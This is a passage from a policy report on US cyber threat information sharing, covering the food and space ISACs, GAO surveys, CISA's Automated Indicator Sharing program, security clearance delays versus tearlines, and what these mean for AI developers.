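Cybersecurity Dive gave a different explanation in 2025, reporting that members had been reluctant to share with competitors and had worried about antitrust law. The difference matters because legal protection might persuade companies to disclose what they know, but it does nothing for a center whose members have nothing to report. Detlefsen's account deserves more weight because he spoke within months of the closure, while the later article drew on the leader of the new food ISAC, who had reason to stress what had changed since 2008. Both explanations could still be true, since fear of competitors might have kept what little information existed from reaching the center.

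Food companies resumed sharing in 2013 through a special interest group inside the IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center. That group became the Food and Ag-ISAC in May 2023, with PepsiCo, Tyson Foods, Cargill and Conagra among its founders. Food Safety Magazine's *Food and Ag-ISAC Forms to Protect Agrifood Sector from Cybersecurity Threats* (2023) describes the change as a renaming. The members wanted a self-governing center for their own industry without giving up the IT-ISAC's analysts and tools, and they got both. The Food and Ag-ISAC's presentation to industry (2024) offered membership in both centers for "one low membership fee."

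The revived center counted 167 ransomware attacks on the sector in 2023, and its members meet every two weeks to discuss threats. Its director, Scott Algeier, credits new legal protections and the trust members built during their years in the IT-ISAC. He told Cybersecurity Dive that members would probably keep sharing even if the 2015 sharing law expired. If he is right, the ten years of practice and the arrival of ransomware probably matter more now than the liability shield, although the shield may have helped companies start sharing.

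It is harder to say how much of the industry the center reaches, because it does not publish its full membership and the companies that have agreed to be named are all very large. Algeier says the center has members of all sizes, with headquarters in 22 states and four countries, and that trade associations can pass its information on to their own members. FMI, formerly the Food Marketing Institute, which hosted the center that failed, says it does this.

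Large companies also depend on the security of smaller ones, because a processor that buys from hundreds of suppliers can lose production when one of them is hacked. The center publishes a security guide for small and medium-sized businesses. Robert Norton, a biosecurity expert at Auburn University, praised the center's work but hoped it would add smaller members.

### An ISAC for the space industry

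Space is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so it has no SCC or lead agency of its own, but its companies still set up an ISAC. A forum on space technology proposed it in 2017, and the contractor Kratos (2019) announced in April that it had paid the start-up costs, drawn up the operating plan and arranged the federal charter. Other early members included the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government.

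The center began operating in February 2021 with 24 members, according to Defense One's *Space Firms Put Aside Rivalries to Share Threat Data* (2021). So even with a willing sponsor, the center took almost two years after its announcement to begin exchanging threat information through its platform.

Space ISAC has since added members and expanded abroad. SpaceNews reported from the 2024 Space Symposium that Capella, which operates radar satellites, was joining as a "founding member," which evidently refers to a membership level rather than a date. AFCEA's *The International Growth of the Space ISAC* describes a hub in Australia, a new university member there and an agreement with Canada's cybersecurity agency. The security vendor Resecurity joined in August 2026.

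Vendors and universities can bring useful expertise, but they add no satellites to the center's coverage, so a rising member count is weak evidence of how many satellite operators take part. The main goal described in the 2024 SpaceNews interview was still to bring together the thousands of satellites in low Earth orbit. The share of those satellites that members operate does not appear to be public.

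### Why members gain more by listening

Companies that join an information-sharing body still have an incentive to stay quiet. A member benefits from other members' reports even if it makes none, and reporting carries risks. Defense One noted that disclosing a threat can reveal a company's weaknesses and help its competitors.

In a hypothetical ISAC with ten members, each member discovers one intrusion a year. Reporting it saves each of the other nine members 1 unit, but the reporting member loses 3 units to legal work and possible embarrassment. The table shows one member's net gain.

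| | The other nine report | The other nine stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| The member reports | 6 | −3 |
| The member stays silent | 9 | 0 |

The member is 3 units better off staying silent in either case. But if all ten stay silent, each gains nothing, when each could have gained 6 units if all had shared. Economists call this free-riding, and the OECD warned that voluntary sharing programs can encourage it.

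A small company that only receives warnings still makes the sector safer, and including it takes the other members almost no extra work. Members do harm when they have something to report and keep it to themselves.

Making reports less risky is one way to encourage them. Space ISAC, like most ISACs, labels information under the traffic light protocol, according to Via Satellite's *Inside the Space ISAC Watch Center* (2025).

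| Label | Who may see the information at Space ISAC |
|---|---|
| Clear | Anyone |
| Green | Members and trusted partners, such as agencies and universities |
| Amber | Members only |
| Red | Only a company directly affected |

When the center's analysts suspect an attack has hit a member, they ask the company about it under the red label. They share what they learn only if the company agrees, and they don't name it. If this reduced the burden of reporting from 3 units to half a unit, silence would still be slightly better for the company, but a little goodwill or the hope of future help could persuade it to report.

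Some large members do contribute. Norm Laudermilch, chief information security officer at the satellite imaging company Vantor, told Via Satellite that his 30-person team gives Space ISAC intelligence about hackers it is watching, and that smaller companies could not afford such a team. He also values the reports Vantor gets back. But most of what he described concerned hackers' conversations on the dark web, not intrusions into Vantor's own network. Via Satellite wrote that companies are generally unwilling to reveal attacks on them.

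### Give-to-get rules and membership tiers

Under a give-to-get rule, only members that submit reports receive other members' reports. In the example, a silent member would gain 0 instead of 9, so it would do better to report and gain 6.

The rule works less well when members differ. A large company with its own analysts may already know most of what the others report. If each report were worth only 0.2 units to it, the nine reports would be worth 1.8 units in total, less than the 3 units it loses by reporting, so it would rather be cut off. The rule could drive away the companies with the most to contribute. It would also exclude small companies that have nobody to look for intrusions, leaving them exposed. If the first food ISAC had applied the rule strictly, it would have had nobody left to send information to. Members can also satisfy the rule with trivial reports, and the center can't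 easily tell when a company is hiding an intrusion.

The Cyber Threat Alliance requires its members to share threat data. Most are security companies that collect this data as part of their business, so they always have something to share. The alliance is therefore a poor test of how the requirement would work for hospitals or water utilities, and good evidence from infrastructure owners seems to be lacking.

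Membership tiers are more common, but they usually address a different problem. These are some of the levels that Space ISAC offers.

| Level | Portal accounts | Access to the Analyst Working Group |
|---|---|---|
| Small business (under $3 million in annual revenue) | 1 | No |
| Silver | 1 | No |
| Gold | 5 | Yes |
| Platinum | 15 | Yes, with a permanent seat |
| Founding | 25 | Yes, plus a permanent seat on the board |

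Space ISAC's founding members keep their permanent seats only while they pay dues. None of the published benefits depends on how much a member reports, so the membership tiers reward payment rather than contribution. The tiers may make joining cheaper for small companies, and even the lowest includes vulnerability disclosures and threat reports. But companies at that level are left out of the group where analysts compare what they are seeing, and the founding members' seats give them lasting influence over the center. Space ISAC has not published figures showing whether the tiers brought in more small companies or more reports.

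Shared hosting can also cut the cost of joining. The food companies stayed with the IT-ISAC instead of paying for a complete new center, and this has at least kept their group going since 2013, twice as long as the first food ISAC lasted.

Governments can also fund partnerships. Federal money helped support the Multi-State ISAC, which passes threat information to state and local governments, until the Trump administration canceled funds in March 2025 that made up half of the center's budget for the rest of the fiscal year. But free access doesn't guarantee participation. CISA's free program for automatically exchanging threat indicators lost participants in the early 2020s.

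## Whether members receive timely and usable information

Joining a partnership helps protect a company only if it can act on the warnings it receives. GAO studied this issue in 2010 by surveying industry representatives, and again in 2023, relying mostly on information from federal agencies. The DHS inspector general has also conducted five reviews of CISA's program for automatically exchanging threat indicators.

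### What companies expected and got in 2010

For the 2010 study, GAO surveyed people from five sectors that rely heavily on computers: banking and finance, communications, the defense industrial base, energy, and information technology. The 56 respondents rated 15 services that federal agencies might provide. The table shows the share who expected each service, and the share who received it, to a "great" or "moderate" extent.

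| Service | Expected | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Timely and actionable threat information | 98% | 27% |
| Timely and actionable alerts | 96% | 27% |
| Actionable classified or sensitive information | 87% | 16% |
| A secure channel for sharing information | 78% | 21% |
| Security clearances | 74% | 33% |
| Quick response to suggestions for improving the partnership | 69% | 10% |
| Taking part in exercises and getting the results | 59% | 18% |
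| Collaboration with international organizations | 49% | 5% |
| Plans for exercises and simulations | 44% | 34% |
| Technical expertise | 35% | 9% |
| Training | 31% | 9% |
| Help assessing vulnerabilities | 30% | 9% |
| Policy expertise | 29% | 25% |
| Financial support | 26% | 0% |
| Penetration testing | 25% | 7% |

Only about 15 of the 56 respondents thought they were getting threat information they could use. The government came closest to meeting expectations on policy expertise, which few respondents expected.

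Leaders of the councils and ISACs chose whom to invite to the survey, to protect their members' identities. As in its earlier studies of the councils, GAO could not generalize from the answers, and it did not report how many people the leaders had invited. The direction of the bias is unclear, because active members may have received better information than most companies did, but they may also have seen the survey as a chance to press for more.

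DHS objected that the survey had asked companies what they needed, not what they expected. GAO replied that it had asked about both. Either way, the "expected" column is less informative than the "received" column, because few companies would decline free warnings.

DHS also argued that classified information is rarely actionable because it usually concerns who is behind an attack, while an engineer needs to know what the attacker is doing and how. Some company representatives partly agreed. One told GAO that classified information wasn't valuable because recipients couldn't share it, and would have preferred unclassified information.

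Officials gave several reasons for falling short. US-CERT, the DHS team that issued warnings at the time, could not favor one company over another, which made it hard to give specific information to a company under attack. It also reviewed each warning for accuracy, and removing classified or law enforcement details could add days. Some officials feared that a multinational company would spread sensitive information around the world. The Department of Energy was more willing to share, which its officials attributed to their long relationship with the sector and the type of information involved.

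Company representatives complained that officials didn't know what companies needed. They wanted warnings about the technology they used, but every sector tended to get the same bulletins. They also had to look for information in too many places. One council official described working with six groups that did almost the same thing and weren't always aware of one another.

### What officials said about companies

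GAO also interviewed the government coordinating councils for the same five sectors. All five expected companies to carry out agreed plans, provide timely and actionable threat information, and commit enough staff and resources. Every council except information technology was satisfied with companies' follow-through on plans, and those four were also satisfied with the threat information companies provided. Only two councils said companies were providing enough staff and resources.

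The ratings varied widely by sector. The communications council said its companies were providing eight of the ten services to a great or moderate extent. The banking and defense councils each reported six, the energy council reported five, and the information technology council reported only one, technical expertise.

Officials rated companies' threat information much more highly than companies rated the government's. The comparison is loose, though, because each government council gave a single rating for a whole industry, while company respondents answered individually. Officials may have been thinking mainly of the companies they worked with most. Officials also told GAO that the information they received lacked depth and detail.

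Companies hesitated to share information because they feared it would be disclosed, as council representatives had said in 2007, and because they worried about losing market share. Security firms worried that the government would pass what they knew to competitors, and some companies would not accept all the conditions that agencies attached to sharing.

A pilot project suggested that a formal agreement could help. Starting in December 2009, DHS, the Defense Department and the financial industry's ISAC exchanged sensitive information that DHS officials said they had not shared before. By the time of GAO's report, the government had sent 494 products and the ISAC had sent 135. GAO did not say how many of these products led a bank to change its defenses.

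### What agencies and councils said in 2023

For its September 2023 report, GAO spoke with 14 federal agencies and seven nonfederal bodies: the Electricity ISAC, the Multi-State ISAC, a council of state and local governments, and the industry councils for water, food and agriculture, electricity, and oil and gas. GAO sorted the agencies' ways of sharing threat information into 11 methods.

| Method | Agencies using it |
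|---|---|
| Threat briefings | 14 |
| Written alerts, advisories and assessments | 14 |
| ISACs | 9 |
| Incident reporting services | 7 |
| Working groups and councils | 6 |
| Systems that detect or block intrusions | 3 |
| Federal collaboration centers, such as the CCC and JCDC | 3 |
| Analysis of suspicious files | 2 |
| Help responding to incidents | 2 |
| Platforms for exchanging threat indicators | 1 |
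| A catalog of software flaws that attackers have exploited | 1 |

CISA used all 11 methods, and the FBI, the Defense Department and the Department of Energy each used more than half. An electric utility could therefore hear from CISA, the FBI and the Department of Energy through several channels each. This resembles the duplication that companies described in 2010.

GAO then asked all 21 organizations open-ended questions about what helped and hindered sharing. Two analysts separately sorted the answers into categories and resolved their disagreements. GAO reported the obstacles that at least seven organizations named.

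| Obstacle | Federal agencies (of 14) | Nonfederal bodies (of 7) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited funding and resources | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Lack of timely sharing | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Limited voluntary sharing | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Lack of actionable information | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Limited relationships | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Federal agencies and nonfederal bodies were each more likely to report problems with the information the other provided. Nine of the 14 agencies said companies volunteered too little, but none of the seven nonfederal bodies did. Four of the nonfederal bodies said the information they received wasn't actionable, compared with five of the agencies. Twenty of the 21 organizations said strong relationships helped, including some that also named limited relationships as an obstacle.

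One industry council gave GAO an example of information arriving late. In October 2021, attackers emailed election officials fake invoices to steal their passwords. The FBI did not share information about the campaign until March 2022. GAO's online summary calls this a briefing, while the full report cites a written FBI notice dated March 29. The notice could still teach officials to recognize the trick, but it came too late to help anyone spot the original emails. Two health agencies also told GAO that CISA and the FBI could take weeks to alert them to an incident in their sector.

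Another council said federal warnings could be vague, and it wanted specific technical details and advice on how to use them. Officials at one ISAC said CISA's automated indicators were not tailored to particular sectors, so companies didn't always know what to do about them.

Some participation figures support the agencies' complaint about voluntary sharing. CISA said it received very few reports through its voluntary incident reporting system. About 15 organizations used its Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which checked network traffic against government threat data, and CISA shut the service down in December 2023. The Department of Energy offered a similar monitoring program to more than 3,000 electricity, oil and gas companies, and 68 of them, about 2 percent, were taking part in June 2022. Some companies may lack the staff to take part. One nonfederal representative said that companies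 in its sector often had only 10 to 15 employees, with few or no cybersecurity specialists.

### What became of GAO's recommendations

In 2023, GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, adopt outcome measures for eight planned improvements to information sharing. It also recommended that CISA assess whether the mix of central and sector-by-sector methods was the best, and whether to retire any of them.

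The White House office agreed that its plan lacked outcome measures but rejected the recommendation as premature, saying that validated measures did not exist and might take years to develop. In December 2024, its officials said they were working to include such measures in the fiscal 2026 edition of the plan. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in August 2026.

CISA accepted GAO's recommendation to assess whether the government had the right channels for sharing information, and DHS set a target of August 31, 2025, for finishing the assessment. The following month, CISA gave GAO notes and agendas from its monthly classified briefings, along with evidence of extra unclassified briefings for agencies to pass on to companies. GAO rated the recommendation partially addressed because CISA had not compared these efforts with its existing methods.

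As of August 2026, GAO listed neither recommendation as fully met. But it had last updated its White House entry in December 2024 and its CISA entry in September 2025, so the White House or CISA could have made progress since.

### Comparing 2010 with 2023

The two studies differ too much for their results to show an improvement between 2010 and 2023. In 2010, 73 percent of respondents were not getting actionable threat information to a great or moderate extent. In 2023, 43 percent of the organizations complained that information wasn't actionable.

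| | 2010 survey | 2023 review |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 56 industry representatives | 14 federal agencies and 7 nonfederal bodies |
| What they were asked | To rate 15 listed services | To name, in their own words, what helped and hindered sharing |
| Industries on the receiving end | Banking, communications, defense, energy, information technology | Energy, water, food and agriculture, plus state and local governments |

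An organization may have a problem that it doesn't mention in an open-ended interview. Two-thirds of the organizations GAO interviewed in 2023 were federal agencies, which send out much of the information they were judging. Four of the seven nonfederal bodies complained, or 57 percent, and one different answer would have changed that share by 14 points.

The different industries may also explain why money seemed to matter more in 2023. The 2010 respondents came from industries with many large companies, and only 26 percent of them expected financial support. In 2023, GAO spoke to the water and food councils, whose sectors include many small operators, and limited funding and resources tied for the most common obstacle.

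The studies do show that some complaints persisted. People in 2010 said that federal information was too vague, too slow and too often restricted, and people in 2023 raised the same problems without a list to prompt them. Between those years, the government created AIS, the CCC and JCDC, which may have reduced the problems but did not end them. All 14 agencies acknowledged in 2023 that at least one of the six obstacles remained in their sectors.

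To measure a trend, GAO would need to ask a random sample of council and ISAC members the 2010 questions every few years. Agencies could also record when they learned of each threat and when they warned companies. Those records would show whether delays were shrinking, without relying on anyone's impressions.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is the only program here with a yearly record. CISA set it up in 2016, after Congress passed the 2015 sharing law, to avoid the delay of human review where possible. A participant's computer sends CISA a threat indicator or a defensive measure, such as a way to block a malicious server. CISA removes the sender's identity and sends the item to other participants' computers in real time.

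The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the inspector general's latest review.

| Year | Federal participants | Nonfederal participants | Total | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 |
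| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 |

Participation and volume fell mostly in different years and for different reasons. In 2021, the number of participants halved while volume dropped 18 percent. In 2022, participation fell 10 percent and volume fell 92 percent.

The volume collapsed because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing. It did so over unspecified security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The recovery in 2024 also depended mostly on one source, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal collection.

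Those shares come to about 4.4 million items in each collection. They were probably the same items, and the inspector general's total includes both sets. Without that one company, AIS would have shared about 1.5 million items in 2024, only modestly more than the year before.

The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA having no strategy to recruit and keep organizations that supplied data, The Record reported in 2024. FedScoop reported that CISA had paused its outreach without explaining why. In an early review covered by Security Magazine, Inspector General John Roth's office had already urged DHS to do more outreach, and DHS OIG (2020) recommended hiring staff for it. CISA began developing a recruitment strategy in September 2024, but a year later it had not finished carrying out the inspector general's recommendation.

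Poor outreach better explains why few new participants joined than why half of the existing ones left in a single year. The information participants received may be part of the reason they left. CISA officials told the inspector general that participants minded the volume less than the difficulty of identifying which items mattered to their sector. Some had little storage on the devices that would use the data, and some avoided unsorted data altogether. Many security products also did not support the format that AIS uses.

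If a hospital loaded all 10 million items into its firewall and one in a thousand was wrong, it would block 10,000 harmless addresses, perhaps including a supplier's. A list sorted down to, say, the 200 addresses that attackers were using against hospitals that week would be far easier to check and use.

Information quality was already a concern when AIS was at its largest. DHS OIG (2022) found that in 2019 and 2020 participation had grown but CISA had made limited progress on the quality of the information, which was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats" (quoted in Inside Cybersecurity, *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*). Since March 2022, CISA has scored each item so that participants can filter out the less reliable ones.

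The evidence in favor of AIS is thin. A joint report by seven inspectors general, summarized by Mondaq, found sharing under the 2015 law adequate despite some barriers. In its 2025 review, DHS OIG checked 34 unclassified items and judged that CISA had shared them promptly and adequately. Those checks provide little evidence of whether companies could use what they received. The inspector general also asked 135 participants for their views. Only ten replied, all private organizations, and they said AIS was useful, but participants who found it useless probably had less reason to reply.

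AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024. It reaches more organizations than that, because some participants are ISACs, which can share the data with their members, and some federal agencies receive it indirectly. CISA promised to finish weighing the program's costs and benefits by June 30, 2026. If it keeps AIS, it plans to make the program part of a new platform that will also carry commercial threat data.

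## Whether security clearances are the bottleneck

AIS carries unclassified data, but some of what companies want from the government is secret, and few respondents to GAO's 2010 survey said they were getting it. Some of those who want to close that gap think too few people in industry have security clearances and the government takes too long to grant them. Others think agencies classify too much, and want more tearlines, which are unclassified versions of secret reports.

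### How a private employee gets access

GAO explains that, under a 2009 executive order, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found the person eligible, the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person needs to know that particular information. A clearance satisfies only the first condition, so a water utility's security director with a Secret clearance has no right to read Secret reports about submarines.

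Applicants for a security clearance need a federal agency to sponsor them, and agencies usually do so because the applicant works for the government or one of its contractors. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their past, investigators check the answers, and adjudicators decide whether the applicant is an acceptable risk. Non-citizens generally cannot get a clearance.

Even with a clearance, employees may discuss and store classified information only in rooms and on computers that the government has approved. Few hospitals or water utilities have such a room, so their employees usually have to travel to a government site.

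A company that wants to keep classified material on its own premises also needs a facility clearance. Officials check, among other things, whether a foreign owner or investor could influence the company. If so, the company may have to take protective steps, such as keeping the investor's representatives away from classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most of this vetting for defense contractors. DCSA aims to finish 90 percent of these reviews within 14 days and the rest within 30, and to have any protective steps in place within an average of 45 days. Actual reviews may take longer.

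### The Homeland Security program

DHS set up a separate clearance program in 2006 for people who protect infrastructure but have no federal contract. *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure* (DHS, 2018) describes the steps. A federal official, such as a sector liaison or a regional security adviser, nominates someone for a Secret clearance and explains why the person needs it. An assistant secretary approves or rejects the nomination. DHS collects the nominee's Social Security number and starts the investigation only after approval.

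The Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP* section, which covers the sharing of classified cybersecurity information, also gives DHS duties similar to those of a company's own security officer. That should make it easier for a small utility to take part.

Congress wrote the program into law in 2015. The U.S. Code's *Clearances* section opened applications to representatives of sector councils and information sharing organizations, to infrastructure owners and operators, and to anyone else the secretary considers appropriate.

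The program is small. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) cut the estimate of yearly nominations from 660 to 550, or about 34 for each of the 16 sectors. Probably fewer of those nominations are for people who are new to the program, because officials also file the form when a cleared person changes employer or is due for a new investigation. According to DHS's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, the equivalent of one and a half employees ran the program at a cost of about $300,000 a year, not including background investigations.

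Chemical Facility Security News (2018), a specialist blog, took the program's limits as a sign that the government shares little classified intelligence with infrastructure companies. But the program may also be small because few people want clearances. CISA based the lower estimate on recent program data and did not say whether fewer people had wanted clearances or officials had nominated fewer.

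Some companies did not know how to apply for security clearances. GAO's *Surface Transportation Threats* (2024) looked at clearances for people who run railroads, pipelines and public transit. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) started between 34 and 50 applications a year for them from fiscal 2018 to 2023, except in fiscal 2022, when it started 124. In August 2023, DHS told TSA and some of its other agencies to stop granting clearances because they had been granting them without the proper authority, though companies could still apply.

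GAO found that some officials and companies misunderstood which part of DHS started clearance applications, whether their number was limited, and which employees qualified. TSA finished new procedures and a fact sheet in July 2025. CISA had emailed a fact sheet to its staff once, which GAO considered inadequate because new employees might never see it.

### How long a clearance takes

Published waiting times differ by months because they measure different things. ClearanceJobs (2026), a news and jobs site for cleared workers, reported DCSA's figures for industry for the last quarter of 2025 and later reported those for April to June 2026. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on another job site, gives times for the whole government. *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a progress report from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives the time for the investigation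 alone.

| Applicants and period | What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA investigations, by the end of March 2026 | Investigation only, fastest 90% of cases | 44 days | 57 days |
| Whole government, July to September 2025 | Whole process, fastest 90% | 92 days | 205 days |
| Industry, October to December 2025 | Whole process, fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
| Industry, April to June 2026 | Whole process, average of all cases | 197 days | 243 days |

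DCSA switched from counting the fastest 90 percent of cases to counting all of them, so the 41-day difference between the last two rows for a Secret clearance does not show that waits grew by that much. Jones found that the council first published the government-wide Secret figure as 104 days, then changed it to 92 three months later without mentioning the revision.

In the latest figures, adjudication was the longest stage of a Secret case, averaging 117 days, about twice the 59 days for investigation. The council described investigations as the fastest in over a decade, but speeding them up leaves most of the wait in place.

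DHS does not appear to publish waiting times for its own program. Its nominees fill in the same federal questionnaire and go through a similar investigation, so they probably wait for months too.

### One indicator on its way to a firewall

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that hackers have rented a server to attack water utilities. The table lists what could delay the server's address in reaching one utility's firewall. The times are invented, except for the 197-day average for a Secret clearance and the 15 days, which is half the time between CISA's monthly classified briefings.

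| Step | Time | Type of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts write a Secret report | 2 days | Analysis |
| The utility's security director gets a clearance, if she has none | 197 days | Clearance |
| She waits for the next classified briefing | 15 days | Schedule |
| The agency approves an unclassified version | 5 days | Declassification |
| An engineer adds the address to the firewall | 1 day | Company |

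If the agency starts work on the unclassified version as soon as the report is ready, the engineer can block the server on day 8, even if no one at the utility has a clearance. A director who already has a clearance hears about the server on day 17, and one who has to apply for a clearance hears on day 214.

Now suppose the agency never approves an unclassified version. The cleared director still learns the address on day 17, but she can't tell her engineers because they have no clearances. Clearing them wouldn't let them block the address, because the firewall is an ordinary computer and nobody may enter classified information into it. She could order them to take the pump controllers off the internet without explaining why, but only if she has the authority and the order doesn't reveal the secret.

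Halving the time it takes to get a clearance would let a new director attend her first briefing about three months sooner, but the engineer would still block the server on day 8. Cutting declassification from five days to one would move the block to day 4 at every utility that received the warning. Declassification can also delay every report, while each person waits for a clearance only once, though the wait starts again when a company replaces a cleared employee with someone who has no clearance.

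Through its Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, CISA could use classified indicators without declassifying them, alongside unclassified ones. But officials told GAO that they had stopped adding new classified indicators during the COVID-19 pandemic, before the service closed.

### The case for each remedy

One argument for more clearances is that companies without cleared staff miss information. Transportation Department officials told GAO that only companies with cleared staff could join some classified briefings on cyber threats. The Environmental Protection Agency said it was working with water utilities to get clearances for key people. Cleared employees can also ask questions and learn why officials are worried, which they couldn't learn from a list of server addresses. Knowing this may help a company decide which protection to buy first.

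One argument for releasing more unclassified information is that it can reach more people than clearances can. Even if all 550 yearly nominations went to new people, the program would take more than five years to clear one person at each of the roughly 3,000 energy companies to which the Department of Energy offers its monitoring program. One unclassified tearline could reach all of them the same day. DHS says that the vast majority of the information it gives companies is already unclassified.

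Some obstacles would remain even if every company had cleared staff. Intelligence agencies often hide the names of American companies in their reports to protect the companies' privacy. TSA officials told GAO that they had trouble getting those names revealed, so they could not warn transportation companies that hackers had targeted them.

Removing classified details isn't always enough to get information to companies, either. One industry council told GAO that companies with operations abroad could not always get even sensitive but unclassified material marked For Official Use Only. According to CyberScoop, DHS officials told an inspector general that federal agencies were still reluctant to contribute to the public collection of threat indicators. They might hold back a tearline for the same reasons.

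Tearlines can also omit too much. If an agency removes the target, timing and method along with the source, it may produce the kind of vague warning that companies complained about in 2010 and 2023.

In 2023, the White House asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review how agencies share threat intelligence with infrastructure companies and whether more people needed clearances, with a target date of June 2024. GAO reported that CISA and other agencies also planned to make it easier to declassify and release the unclassified parts of threat indicators stored in classified systems.

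The second remedy should do more for warnings about particular servers or software flaws, because a company's engineers have to use those on ordinary computers. Clearances are more useful for decisions about money and priorities, which a few senior people can make without repeating what they heard. Neither side has good measurements. Agencies could settle much of the argument by recording how long each warning waited for declassification and how many warnings they never released.

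### One-day access, monthly briefings and uncleared contractors

Industry applicants now wait an average of 243 days for a permanent Top Secret clearance. Officials have sometimes bypassed that wait, as they did when they gave chief executives one-day clearances for the ESF's briefings, so the government can move much faster when it wants to brief a particular person.

One-day access removes almost all the clearance delay but doesn't declassify the information, so an executive still can't share it with engineers who lack clearances. The BIOS project could work because NSA was already dealing with the manufacturers and the likely fix appeared in NIST's public guidelines. One-day access therefore seems best suited to persuading an executive to approve a fix that engineers can discuss openly.

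CISA's monthly classified briefings give cleared industry officials more regular access to classified information. CISA told GAO in September 2025 that the briefings helped meet the need for timely and actionable information. But a monthly schedule is poorly suited to threats that change quickly. If hackers use each server for seven days and officials learn about new servers evenly through a 30-day month, fewer than a quarter of the servers would still be in use at the next briefing. The briefings are better suited to threats that last for months, such as a foreign campaign against a whole industry.

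The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center runs a voluntary program that shares classified and unclassified threat information with defense contractors. According to GAO, more than 1,000 companies were using it by 2023. At that time, a contractor needed a facility clearance to join. In 2024, the department opened the program to contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified defense information on their own systems, whether or not they have a clearance.

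The rule change suggests that defense officials thought uncleared companies could use the unclassified information and were worth protecting. NSA made a similar choice when it gave its collaboration center an unclassified working space. Neither decision proves that the wider sharing improved security. The Defense Department could test whether clearance affects how companies respond to unclassified warnings by sending the same warning to similar cleared and uncleared members and comparing how quickly they fix the flaw.

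### What this means for AI developers

An AI developer with a classified government contract can get clearances for the staff who work on it. A developer without one would probably need a DHS nomination. AI is not one of the 16 infrastructure sectors, but the 2015 law covers representatives of information sharing organizations (which could include an AI-ISAC) and anyone else the secretary considers appropriate. So DHS probably doesn't need a new law to clear a developer's security staff, but it would need to expand a program that had one and a half employees.

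The citizenship requirement for clearances is likely to be a bigger problem for AI developers than for water utilities, because AI developers recruit researchers from around the world. Suppose 60 people protect a developer's most valuable models from theft, and 20 of them are not US citizens. Even if the other 40 all got clearances, the 20 could not hear a classified warning, and their colleagues could not discuss it with them. Foreign investors could also complicate a developer's facility clearance.

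The number of cleared employees at the leading AI companies does not appear to be public, nor does the number of foreign nationals on their security teams. The Anthropic engineers who were reportedly working at NSA in 2026 presumably had clearances or worked under some special arrangement. But they may not be allowed to bring warnings back to Anthropic, which is a different job from helping NSA use a model.

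Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that existing bodies lack the classified computers and highly cleared staff that government and developers would need to analyze threats together. She wants a permanent classified channel. A national security memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave agencies until October 3 to build partnerships with industry on matters including threat intelligence and personnel vetting. Hersman thinks the memorandum focuses too much on cyber threats and neglects biological, chemical and nuclear ones.

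Her distinction affects the choice between clearances and tearlines. If foreign hackers are trying to steal a model, the developer's engineers need much the same information as the water utility, such as a server address, and an unclassified warning can supply it. A developer that wants to stop its model from helping someone build a biological weapon may need to know which technical step is hardest for the attacker. That information may itself be the secret, and removing it would make the report useless.

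The case for clearances is therefore stronger for weapons risks than for most cyber threats. But cleared employees would still have trouble using what they learned. If they built a filter that blocked questions about one secret step, other engineers and users who tested the filter could learn that the step was important. Government staff could instead test the model on classified computers and tell the developer only how serious the problem was, though the developer might struggle to fix it without knowing the details.

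Timing also favors having government staff run the tests. The government gets up to 30 days with a model under President Trump's voluntary testing program. At the current average wait, an engineer whose sponsor applied for a Secret clearance on the first day of that period would still be waiting more than five months after the period ended.

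## Whether any partnership has measurably improved security

Few evaluators have checked whether partnerships make companies harder to break into. A company can hold clearances and read every warning without becoming more secure. The closest thing to a direct test is a 2011 trial in which NSA helped filter defense contractors' internet traffic. Reviewers found that NSA's secret data had added little to what the contractors already knew.

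### The 2011 defense contractor pilot

The Defense Department launched the Defense Industrial Base Cyber Pilot in mid-2011. NSA supplied signatures, which are patterns that identify malicious code or suspicious network behavior. According to EPIC, the carriers AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink used them to filter defense contractors' traffic, so NSA did not have to monitor the contractors' networks directly. The carriers quarantined malicious email and redirected traffic bound for harmful sites. A contractor that relied on its carrier did not have to handle the classified signatures itself.

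About halfway through the pilot's planned 90 days, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said it had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, Miles reported in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*. Lynn also said the pilot "appears to be cost effective," according to Dark Reading's *DOD Expanding Contractor Cybersecurity Program*, which gave no cost figure.

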